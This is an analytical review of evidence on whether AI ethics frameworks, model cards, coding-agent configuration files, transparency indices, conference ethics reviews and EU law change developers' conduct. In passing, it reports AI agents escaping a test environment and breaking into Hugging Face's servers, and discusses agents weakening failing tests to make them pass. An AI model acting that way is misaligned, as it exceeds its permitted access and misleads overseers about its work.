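Most interviewees did not think ethical decisions were theirs to make. They saw themselves as upholding standards set by senior management, and some assumed that another team had already checked for problems. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Another said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". If engineers leave ethics to the product manager, who leaves it to senior management, a concern may never reach anyone who feels responsible for it. Srinivasan and colleagues found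 a similar diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents.

In the survey, 77% of respondents said that they or their team were unclear about what responsible use of generative AI looks like. About 80% reported doing at least one thing to use it responsibly:

| Practice | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 47% |
| Taking training in ethical or responsible AI | 43% |
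| Asking about the limits of the data or model | 38% |
| Testing for fairness or bias | 30% |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25% |
| Attacking the system deliberately to find weaknesses | 14% |

People most often did what took little effort, especially things one person could do without delaying a launch. The pattern is plausible, but the exact figures may not be reliable. For instance, when asked which difficulties they faced, 27% of respondents ticked "none" and 77% ticked that they were unclear about what responsible use means. Those add up to 104%, so some people must have ticked both, even though the two answers contradict each other.

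Smith and colleagues also found that respondents were more likely to report each of these practices if they reported leadership commitment, ethical principles or a policy on generative AI. The abstract describes some practices as "up to fourteen times more likely", but that figure is an odds ratio for the link between having a policy and deliberately attacking the system. If 5% of people without a policy did this, an odds ratio of 14.4 would mean that about 43% of people with one did, which is between eight and nine times the share. The estimate is also likely to be imprecise, because only about 43 respondents reported the practice.

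The survey is weak evidence that a policy causes people to test more, because a company that cares about safety may well write a policy and also pay for testing. Respondents described both their workplace and their own behaviour, so those who think well of their employer may have been generous about both. Only half of those surveyed called themselves product managers, and using a chatbot at work was enough to qualify for the survey, so many may never have built an AI product. Google funded the research, and a large technology company helped recruit the interviewees but did not see their answers.

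*Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* (Akbar, Khan and colleagues, 2025) combined a literature review with a survey and ranked 20 possible motivators. Diverse teams, oversight bodies, leaders responsible for ethical AI and strict data standards ranked near the top. The ranking reflects people's opinions about what would help, and doesn't show that any of the 20 changes what developers do.

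Practitioners who want more support from their leaders often appeal to the company's interests, such as its reputation, customers' requests for explainable systems, or the law. The reviewers found that these arguments often help, but several studies they cover warn that companies may then do only the ethical work that pays, as Hagendorff would expect.

### Developers who think it doesn't apply to them

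Many people who volunteer for studies of responsible AI already care about it. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, set out to study everyone else. They began by spending about 22 hours in meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation in 2023, and interviewed some of its staff.

The organisation had a governance team that provided templates, training and personal coaching, but its data scientists mostly ignored these. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation when filling in a system design template. One team completed its templates afterwards, and only to show clients that it had complied. Responsible AI came up just once in the project meetings, in passing. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately said the project had none.

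The study covered a single organisation, and the researchers relied on notes because they were not allowed to record. But they saw what people did with the templates. A survey that asked whether the organisation had responsible AI templates, training and a governance team would have shown only that it had all three.

Nahar and colleagues suspected that news stories about biased algorithms no longer had any effect on people whose projects had no obvious connection with race or gender. So they built an AI system that writes short stories about how a developer's own project could cause harm. They wanted the stories to be "sticky", by which they meant concrete, surprising and severe. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift. It keeps postponing the repairs until the lift breaks down with a disabled employee inside.

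The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners. Each practitioner first looked for possible harms in their own project without stories, then for a different type of harm with stories to read. The researchers randomly assigned each person either sticky stories or plainer AI-written ones of similar length.

| Average per person | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
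| Minutes spent with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed without stories | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Harms listed with stories | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Because the researchers assigned the stories at random, the sticky stories probably did make people look harder. They identified about one extra harm each. The extra time is harder to interpret, since people could ask for more stories and one participant spent 31 minutes on five stories. The system also favours the most severe harms, which may not be the most likely ones. One participant called a story "hypothetically possible, but very implausible", but then recognised that the project could work less well for code that wasn't in English.

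Two months later the researchers asked 25 of the participants whether they had changed anything. Nine replied. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. None of the three who had read plain stories described a concrete change. This is encouraging, but nobody verified the reported changes, and participants who had changed something had more reason to reply.

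The researchers had difficulty finding participants who were unenthusiastic about responsible AI. They advertised a study about evaluating machine-learning models, without stressing ethics, and received 291 responses. They then filtered out people who expressed a strong interest in responsible AI. Even so, five of the 29 participants were active supporters of it, and only two openly dismissed it. Studies that recruit people to talk about ethics probably attract even more supporters, so their results may overstate how well an ordinary team would receive a framework.

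### How people who care can still lose sight of a concern

Commitment doesn't guarantee that someone will act on a concern, either. Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose to study AI used against human trafficking partly because people in that field share a strong moral purpose. From interviews conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, they identified four points at which a concern can disappear.

1. *Perception.* Someone doesn't see the concern. One interviewee, who searched for traffickers by combining visa, travel and financial records, had almost nothing to say when the researchers asked about racial profiling.
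2. *Judgement.* Someone sees it but thinks that something else matters more. Another investigator regarded strict protection of personal data as a hindrance to finding victims.
3. *Action.* Someone wants to act but can't, or leaves it to others. A researcher building a tool to detect forced labour at sea wanted to spend time with the people it would affect, but had neither the money nor the contacts. A technology developer said that ethics was up to whoever applied the technology.
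4. *Materialisation.* The concern influences the design, but the result is too narrow, never goes into use or doesn't last. Some tools fell out of use after staff left.

These points resemble the steps from framework to benefit, and they seem to need different remedies. A question card might help with perception, but it won't fund a researcher's fieldwork or keep a tool running after its maker has left.

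Some concerns did change a system. The makers of a chatbot for people at risk of exploitation assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so they required no account, added a quick-exit button, and reset conversations after two hours of inactivity. Another team decided not to collect photographs of workers, although frontline staff wanted them, because the risk to the workers was too great.

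The trials of RESOLVEDD and ECCOLA produced few design decisions as specific as these. Do-Ngoc and Carmel link people's ability to act on concerns to spare time, experience in more than one profession, contact with the people affected, and a mandate from the organisation. They don't credit a framework. A framework might still have helped the team record why it collected no photographs.

The study includes no observations of people at work or interviews with trafficking survivors, so it can't show, for example, whether the chatbot made anyone safer. But it weakens the idea that commercial pressure explains every failure to act, because concerns also went unaddressed in research and law enforcement.

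### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, became public. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides.

OpenAI said it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

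The three dismissed researchers accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The three said in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

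The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. OpenAI hasn't published what the researchers allegedly disclosed, and both sides have reputations to protect. If the researchers are right, the case is a serious example of the personal risk that Ali and colleagues describe. It can't show how common such cases are, at OpenAI or elsewhere, because reporters cover dismissals at a famous company but not developers who quietly drop an objection. If OpenAI is right, the case is about confidentiality and offers little evidence of how the company treats dissent.

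The dismissals could make other staff more cautious in either case, because colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure what is safe to say. Researchers could look for this by comparing confidential staff surveys from before and after October 2026, if the company asked the same questions both times.

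## Traces in published documents and code repositories

Researchers can count what developers publish, such as documentation, code and the instructions they write for their AI tools, rather than question the developers themselves. The results don't depend on memory or on who volunteers, but researchers can seldom tell from a document why someone wrote it.

Suppose the hiring team publishes a model card with the sentence "This model may be less accurate for women." The team may have compared its results for men and women because model cards have a heading for that, found the gap and started retraining, which would be a change in conduct. If it had always made the comparison and only now begun to publish it, only its reporting would have changed. Or someone may have copied the sentence from another model's card without testing anything. A researcher who counts cards that mention bias would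 count this one in all three cases.

### Instructions to coding agents

Many software projects now contain configuration files that give AI coding agents standing instructions, either for the whole project or for a single task such as reviewing code. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) searched 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public code repositories on GitHub for statements that matched any of Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles, a voluntary government list. They found at least one such statement in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the repositories.

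| Principle | Share of files | Typical instruction to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a person's approval before committing or deleting anything |
| Transparency and explainability | 16.0% | Explain changes and admit what you haven't tested |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords and keys out of code and logs |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Don't weaken tests to make them pass |
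| Fairness | 5.6% | Make text translatable and screens accessible |
| Contestability | 1.2% | Report judgement calls so that the user can override them |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Keep the author's own style when editing |
| Wellbeing | 0.6% | Limit how much work you create for volunteer reviewers |

The researchers split each file at its headings and used two language models to classify every section. A section counted as relevant if either model matched it to a principle, and a file counted if any of its sections did. At first the prompt contained only the definitions of the principles, and the models flagged about 13% of the files. After labelling 1,055 files by hand, the researchers estimated that the models had missed about two-thirds of the relevant ones, and they added examples of borderline cases to the prompt.

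With the final prompt, about 15% of the flagged files were mistakes, and the models missed about 11% of the relevant ones. These errors nearly cancel out (0.394 × 0.85/0.89 ≈ 0.38), so the published figure is probably close to what the human labellers would have found. But the jump from 13% suggests that much of the total consists of statements whose connection to ethics isn't obvious. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some of these statements may reflect good engineering practice rather than ethics. For example, developers kept passwords out of their code long before anyone wrote principles for AI.

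Counting whole files also favours long ones. If each section has a 10% chance of matching a principle, a file with five sections has a 41% chance of being counted and a file with ten has a 65% chance. This may partly explain why task-specific files were counted more often than project-wide ones.

The count can include instructions that oppose transparency. In a closer analysis, 15 files dealt with crediting AI for its work, and all were classed under transparency. Six of them contained instructions to remove any sign of the agent's involvement, including one that read "Nothing carries AI attribution".

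That closer analysis covered 702 samples from 679 files. The instructions were for developers, maintainers or other members of the project's community in 57% of the samples, and for the software's users or society in only 20%. None of the 93 files on fairness mentioned discrimination or bias. The hiring team's file could count under three principles without mentioning the gap between men and women if the team told its agent to ask before deleting data, keep applicants' names out of logs and make the recruiters' screen work for blind users.

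Nobody has tested whether agents obey these instructions. A written safety specification helped the agent teams in Srinivasan's experiment, but those teams had an unusually clear goal. Only 1.4% of the files with ethics-related statements were settings or script files, which can block an action automatically. The rest mostly rely on the agent to follow written advice. The models may have missed some constraints that developers wrote as code.

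### Model cards and dataset cards

Gao and others analysed 265 ethics-related documents in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) and found mostly descriptions of ethical problems and restrictions on use. Such warnings are meant to guide other people, so they are weak evidence that the developers did anything differently themselves.

The best-known large audit is by Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?* They examined Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, as it stood in October 2022. Of its 74,970 models, 32,111 (43%) had a card, and those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to check which sections each card contained:

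| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Developers thus tended to describe how they had made a model and leave out what was wrong with it. When they reported test results, they usually gave one figure for the whole test set, and a card like that would not have shown the hiring model's gap.

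Cards have since become more common. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports a card file for 66% of about three million models in September 2026, but doesn't check whether the files had meaningful content. On the same platform, 99.5% of demonstration apps had a card, but an app won't run without one, so that figure isn't evidence of developers' interest in documentation.

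Coverage of ethics in model cards still seems thin. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) cites a 2026 analysis by García-Barceló and colleagues in which only 16.8% of 61,665 model cards had an ethics section. Dataset cards, which serve some of the same purposes as datasheets, look no better. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite an audit by Kapitsaki in which 3.5% of 11,682 cards for popular datasets described where the data came from and 6.8% had a section on bias and limitations.

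Inferring a trend from different audits is risky. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of 100 model cards, while Liang's study found an evaluation section in 15% of cards. Developers may have improved their reporting, but the later sample was small and the two studies defined their categories differently.

An audit that reads only model cards can also miss information published elsewhere. Xu and colleagues scored 26 models that write code on how much their publishers disclosed about 20 subjects, including consent, wages and emissions. The average was 1.77 out of 5 when they read only the model cards and 2.82 when they also followed the cards' references to papers and other documents. The extra reading reversed the apparent trend. Among large changes between successive releases, the cards alone showed 14 declines and 7 improvements, while the fuller search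 showed 7 declines and 16 improvements. Information on wages and working conditions was scarce in both searches.

Filled-in sections can mislead too. In Liang's audit, 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact matched text that model-building software inserts automatically. Without that software, about 0.3% of cards would have had such a section, instead of 2%. Liang and colleagues still welcomed these sections because the software tracks emissions, which few developers would otherwise have reported.

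The researchers also tested whether adding a model card affects downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers then compared the change in downloads from the three weeks before to the three weeks after with the change for 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the other batch of 26 models, downloads rose by about 2%, the same as for the comparison models.

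Liang and colleagues suggest that the American Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This isn't convincing, since the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and should have affected the comparison models too. The result is mixed, and downloads measure what users do, not what developers do. The experiment also couldn't show whether writing a card makes developers reflect on their choices, because the models' developers didn't write these cards.

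### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers can examine the most prominent developers one by one because there are few of them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group led from Stanford has run since 2023, lists 100 kinds of information, from the sources of a company's training data to how it enforces its rules for users. A company gets one point for each kind it discloses.

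Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of the index. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every item independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

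The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* puts the latest fall in its headline, though it adds that the criteria had changed. The list of companies had changed as well. Nine companies appeared in both 2024 and 2025, and these are the scores of eight of them:

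| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |

The average for these eight fell by only about six points, from 53 to 47. The ninth, AI21 Labs, fell slightly, to 66. Much of the 17-point fall therefore comes from a change in which companies were scored, including the addition of four that averaged about 22. Even the six-point fall is hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 items stayed the same and several of the others became stricter.

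Individual items provide better evidence of a decline in disclosure, since some show clear changes in what companies report. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025, although its model still required computing power. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

The rise from 2023 to 2024 was also largely a change in reporting. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to write reports for the first time, and according to Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the Index, these disclosed information on an average of 16.6 previously unpublished items. In 2025, company-written reports still scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled, partly because outsiders can't find unpublished information. But the companies that wrote reports also did somewhat better on six items that anyone could check, such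 as whether a model's weights were public, so they may be more open in general.

The Index measures transparency, much of it about the product, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean that a company behaves well or that its system is harmless. The Index awards points for describing how data workers are paid, whatever the pay. A company can sometimes earn a point by saying that it lacks the requested information and naming the firm that has it.

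Standard wording appears here too. Anthropic's entry gives the same explanation for 27 items, that the information is proprietary. IBM's answers closely follow the format of the researchers' examples but contain real information, such as an estimate that its model cost $10 million. A shared format is therefore poor evidence that an answer is boilerplate.

### Comparisons that would separate conduct from reporting

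None of these studies recorded whether developers had used an ethics-by-design framework, so their findings can't show whether a framework had any effect. To test for one, researchers could find teams that adopted a framework on a known date and compare how their models changed afterward with how models changed at similar teams that didn't adopt one. Liang and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study downloads, but a study of frameworks would have to measure something about the system, such as its error rates for men and women.

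In the hiring example, researchers would run the same test on successive versions of the model. If the gap narrowed after the team began using model cards, but stayed the same at similar companies without them, the cards probably changed the team's conduct. If the team began to mention the gap but did not narrow it, only its reporting changed. Outsiders can run this comparison on public models whose earlier versions are still available, but rarely on models that a company keeps private.

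A change in reporting is easiest to recognise when a company discloses something new about a model it has already trained. If Meta published the sources of Llama 4's training data, its score could rise, but the data would be the same. Evidence of changed conduct would have to come from the next model, for instance if Meta began to pay for material it previously took without permission.

Researchers can find copied text by searching for identical wording in unrelated projects, as Liang and colleagues did with the environmental sections. That method is becoming less reliable because language models can now draft a card from a project's files, as in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026). The wording may be new even if no developer has thought about the contents. It is better to check whether the card makes specific claims and whether they are true. If the hiring team's card gives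 rates of 75% and 60%, someone with access to the model and the test data can try to reproduce them.

Configuration files are the easiest traces to test, because researchers can give the same agent the same tasks with and without an instruction. If, for example, an agent weakens failing tests in 20 of 100 runs without the instruction and in 5 of 100 with it, the instruction clearly affects the agent, whether the developer wrote it carefully or copied it. The finished software might still be the same if the developers would have caught the weakened tests in code review.

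## Reviews, submission rules and laws that make ethics work compulsory

Munn and Mittelstadt both argue that ethical principles need enforcement. Universities, conferences, funders and legislators have since made some ethics work compulsory, and a few have recorded the results. Most of this evidence concerns academic researchers, who don't have to meet clients' launch deadlines.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

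American universities have boards that review research on people, but federal rules tell them not to consider the long-range effects of applying the results. An AI project without human participants may therefore get no ethics review at all. Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap, in partnership with an AI institute on campus that awards research grants. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works:

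1. Researchers attach a statement of at least a page to their grant proposal. They describe the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and say which design decisions will reduce those risks.
2. The institute judges the proposals on merit and forwards those it wants to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments.
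4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. All the researchers receive comments, and some have to reply.
5. Those researchers answer the objections or commit to changes, over several rounds if necessary. The panel then makes its recommendation and the institute, which has the final say, releases the money.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals and sent 16 of them (39%) back for a reply: all six large grants and 10 of the 35 small "seed" grants. One of the large projects planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, and whether the system might learn to concentrate on the students least likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing for classrooms with a teacher present and to testing the system with diverse groups. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals.

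Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review* reports that 58% of respondents to a survey of the seed projects said the review had influenced their research design (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%). People from 23 of the 35 projects replied. The interviews suggest a smaller effect so far. Only four of the 16 interviewees could name a concrete change they had made, though one of these was considering making privacy the project's main research question. Six others expected the review to shape their projects later. Five saw no effect on their design, and one had already collected the data that the panel's comments were about.

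The study had no comparison group, and nobody asked the researchers about their habits beforehand. A few had applied partly because the grant came with an ethics review. The evidence that the review identified new ethical issues is stronger because it comes from the project documents. In 26 of the 35 seed projects, the panel raised one that the researchers had left out of their statement.

By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). One team developing a tool to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realised while preparing its statement that someone could use the tool to develop poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards. The team consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for more help. Neither account of the review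 includes the number of teams that kept their commitments after receiving funding.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement on the possible benefits and harms of the work. The statement didn't count towards the page limit. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that official guidance was limited. The guidance did allow researchers to write that a statement was not applicable if their work was very theoretical.

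Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and 10% of papers effectively opted out, ranging from 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning to 25% of theory papers. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, some of whose authors had worked mainly on ethical analysis. In a separate survey, the vast majority of authors said they had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

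Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. This measure is crude because a sentence about helping doctors might contain neither. Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements, of which 24% discussed bias and 19% privacy, but only 10% mentioned the environment and 6% labour. Authors may have confused the statement with the impact sections of grant applications. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, observe that funders tend to ask about public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harms.

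Authors also risked little by writing a poor statement, because the conference set no standard of quality. Reviewers could flag the paper itself as unethical, but only 13 flagged papers went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven conditionally.

In 2021 the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. One item asked whether the authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. This made it clearer that the conference wanted to hear about harms, but the discussion now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page, which authors could also use for more results. Authors could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, which made its length harder to measure. Ashurst and colleagues' figures therefore can't show whether the checklist worked better than the statement.

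They also can't show whether the statement changed any research, because most authors write their papers when the work is nearly finished and the researchers had no earlier versions to compare.

### What authors change after an ethics flag

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, did compare versions of papers. They studied ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, which publishes its reviews and rejected papers. Between 2022 and 2026, reviewers flagged 2,498 submissions for ethical concerns, and 1,857 of those were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers found later public versions of 446 and checked whether the authors had addressed the concern.

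| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that the researchers could see | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly in wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| In methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The 76 papers that visibly changed included some whose authors had removed identifying details from data, obtained ethics approval or added safety tests. Some of these authors might have done so without a flag. But a flag can be mistaken, so leaving the work unchanged is sometimes reasonable. The researchers also could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. If authors abandoned 5% of the 1,857 for this reason, that would be about 93 projects, more than the 76.

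Nishi and colleagues then read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. The students who had to use RESOLVEDD likewise showed no wish to keep using it once the requirement ended. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so a new set of reviewers might easily miss it. The researchers recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, and that conferences offer ethics review before the data collection and experiments are finished.

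### Ethics review in EU research funding

Researchers who apply to Horizon Europe must go through an ethics review, and following the voluntary Ethics by Design guidance is one way to prepare for it. The EU's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) recommends the approach and says it will make compliance much easier.

Applicants must declare whether their project develops or uses AI. If it does, they must explain how they will avoid bias, inform users and protect people's rights. The hiring team would also have to answer "yes" when asked whether its system could discriminate and whether it influences human decisions, and then describe its safeguards. According to the instructions, some designs could not receive funding, such as systems that risk manipulating people or hiding that they are AI.

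According to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026), the European Commission then screens the proposals with the help of independent experts, and gives those with serious or complex issues a fuller assessment before anyone signs a grant agreement. The experts can clear a project, add conditions to the agreement or ask for more information. If they still refuse clearance after a second assessment, the EU cannot fund the project. The Commission can also check projects later and, in severe cases, reduce or end the grant. For AI projects, slides by Karatzas (2022) add that scientific evaluators judge the system's technical robustness, and the ethics experts take that judgement into account.

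Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of whether the Ethics by Design guidance changes the projects that use it. The closest evidence is about ethics review in all fields under the previous programme, Horizon 2020. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) examined 8,482 proposals selected for funding under two large schemes. Reviewers attached ethical conditions to 4,936 of them (58%). In those proposals, applicants had identified about 8,000 ethical issues and reviewers about 18,300.

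The comparison makes applicants look worse than they are, because it leaves out proposals that passed without conditions. *Ethics appraisal procedure in 79,670 Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals* (De Waele, Wizel and colleagues, 2021) reports only slight differences in awareness between applicants and reviewers in one of the same schemes. Both studies had authors from the EU agencies that manage the grants. Neither the issues nor the conditions show what researchers went on to do.

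Outsiders may find it hard to learn more. *Automating EU Borders, Broken Checks and Balances* (Chiusi, 2024) describes how an attempt to assess the methods and ethics of EU-funded border security projects failed after more than a year.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act will turn several practices from voluntary frameworks into legal duties for companies that develop high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit:

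- *Risk management.* Developers must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. This resembles the threats and controls in IEEE 7000.
- *Data governance.* They must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and record where the data came from. Datasheets ask for much of the same information.
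- *Technical documentation.* They must describe the system, their main design choices and the reasons for them. This is a legal form of process transparency.
- *Instructions for use.* They must tell customers about the system's accuracy and limits, including its performance for particular groups where appropriate, as a model card does.
- *Human oversight.* They must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it.

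The hiring model would fall under these rules, so its developers would have to check it for bias. But the Act sets no maximum gap between men and women, so they would still have to decide whether nine percentage points was acceptable and be ready to justify their decision. For most stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, developers check their own compliance before sale. Public authorities can investigate later, order a company to withdraw a system, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

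None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that they were due to begin for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new date as 2 August 2028, and says the delay was partly meant to give companies access to technical standards and guidelines before they have to comply. Other parts of the Act already apply, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly delayed the requirements without fixing this.

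Any change in developers' practice so far would therefore be preparation for the high-risk rules, not compliance with them. The new dates give researchers a chance to measure systems' error rates before December 2027 and again afterwards. AI built into products, which has eight more months to comply, could serve as a rough comparison.

### The precedent of privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required privacy by design since 2018. Developers seem to treat privacy as a more settled part of their job than other ethical concerns. Smith and colleagues' respondents reported protecting privacy more often than testing for fairness, and the harbour project's acceptance criteria included data protection law.

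These examples fit the idea that law changes practice, but they don't compare the same developers before and after 2018. Privacy may also be easier to work on than fairness, because a developer can delete unnecessary data without first choosing between competing definitions.

Existing rules can also narrow what people think of as an ethical issue. Stanford's form asked about risks to society, but 14 of the 35 seed proposals discussed matters such as participants' consent and data security, which university boards already review. Researchers apparently wrote about the kinds of ethical issues they had already been required to address. Similarly, a developer who has learned that ethics means data protection might overlook the hiring model's gap.

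### Who reviews, when and with what power

| Rule | Who reviews | When | Power to refuse | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford review | Faculty panel from many disciplines | Before researchers receive the grant | Can delay the money or advise against funding; the institute decides | 58% of survey respondents report an influence on design |
| NeurIPS statement, 2020 | Conference reviewers, with ethics advisers for a few papers | After most of the research | Can reject the paper | 90% of papers have a statement; effect on research unknown |
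| ICLR ethics flags | Conference reviewers | After most of the research | Can count against the paper, but only at that conference | 17% of later versions have changed methods or procedures |
| EU funding review | Independent experts and the European Commission | Before the grant, with possible checks later | Can refuse, reduce or end funding | Conditions on 58% of selected proposals in two earlier schemes |
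| AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the developer, then public authorities | Before sale and during use | Can order withdrawal and impose fines | None yet; the duties start in December 2027 |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the rules. Timing seems to matter. One Stanford interviewee couldn't act on the panel's comments because the data already existed, and nearly all conference authors are in the same position.

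It is less clear how much the power to refuse matters. At ICLR, authors often dropped their concessions once reviewers could no longer influence the decision, which suggests that it matters a good deal. At Stanford, however, 67% of the respondents who had to reply to the panel said the process had influenced their design, not much more than the 58% among all respondents. Most of the others had only written a statement and read the comments. The samples are tiny, and everyone knew that funding depended on the review, so this doesn't show that advice alone would have worked. A funder could test this by requiring a reply from a random half of the projects that raise moderate concern and only sending comments to the rest.

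### Does compulsion lead to box-ticking?

Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, who see it as a hurdle to clear before they start. *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI* describes the table that Horizon 2020 applicants had to fill in as essentially a checklist. The other cases show signs of box-ticking too. Some NeurIPS statements consisted only of "Not applicable", and a third of the later versions of flagged ICLR papers had changed mainly in wording. An engineer who went through several rounds of the Stanford review said the last one felt "a little bit like busy work".

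But many people did more than they had to. Three-quarters of the theory papers at NeurIPS included a statement of some kind, although their authors could probably have opted out. All the Stanford respondents were willing to go through the review again. Everyone who had been asked to reply to the panel would do so voluntarily, as would 63% of those who hadn't, and the rest would do so only if required. These answers may be too favorable, because the respondents were speaking to the people who ran the review and had nothing to lose by saying yes. However, the RESOLVEDD students complained despite being in a similar position.

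One difference may be that the Stanford researchers heard back from somebody who had read their work. The panel asked one team how it would share its findings on sea levels with indigenous communities near the ice sheets. The team explained that living close to the ice didn't mean a greater change in sea level, and the panel dropped the question. The researcher said that if the panel had insisted on an answer for the form, the team would have been "servicing a bureaucratic process".

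The wording of a requirement can also make box-ticking harder. In early versions of the Stanford statement, researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers required them to say what they would do about it. Researchers can still make empty promises. One team said only that it would take privacy seriously. The panel sent that proposal back, and the team eventually committed to explaining its privacy protections in every paper from the project.
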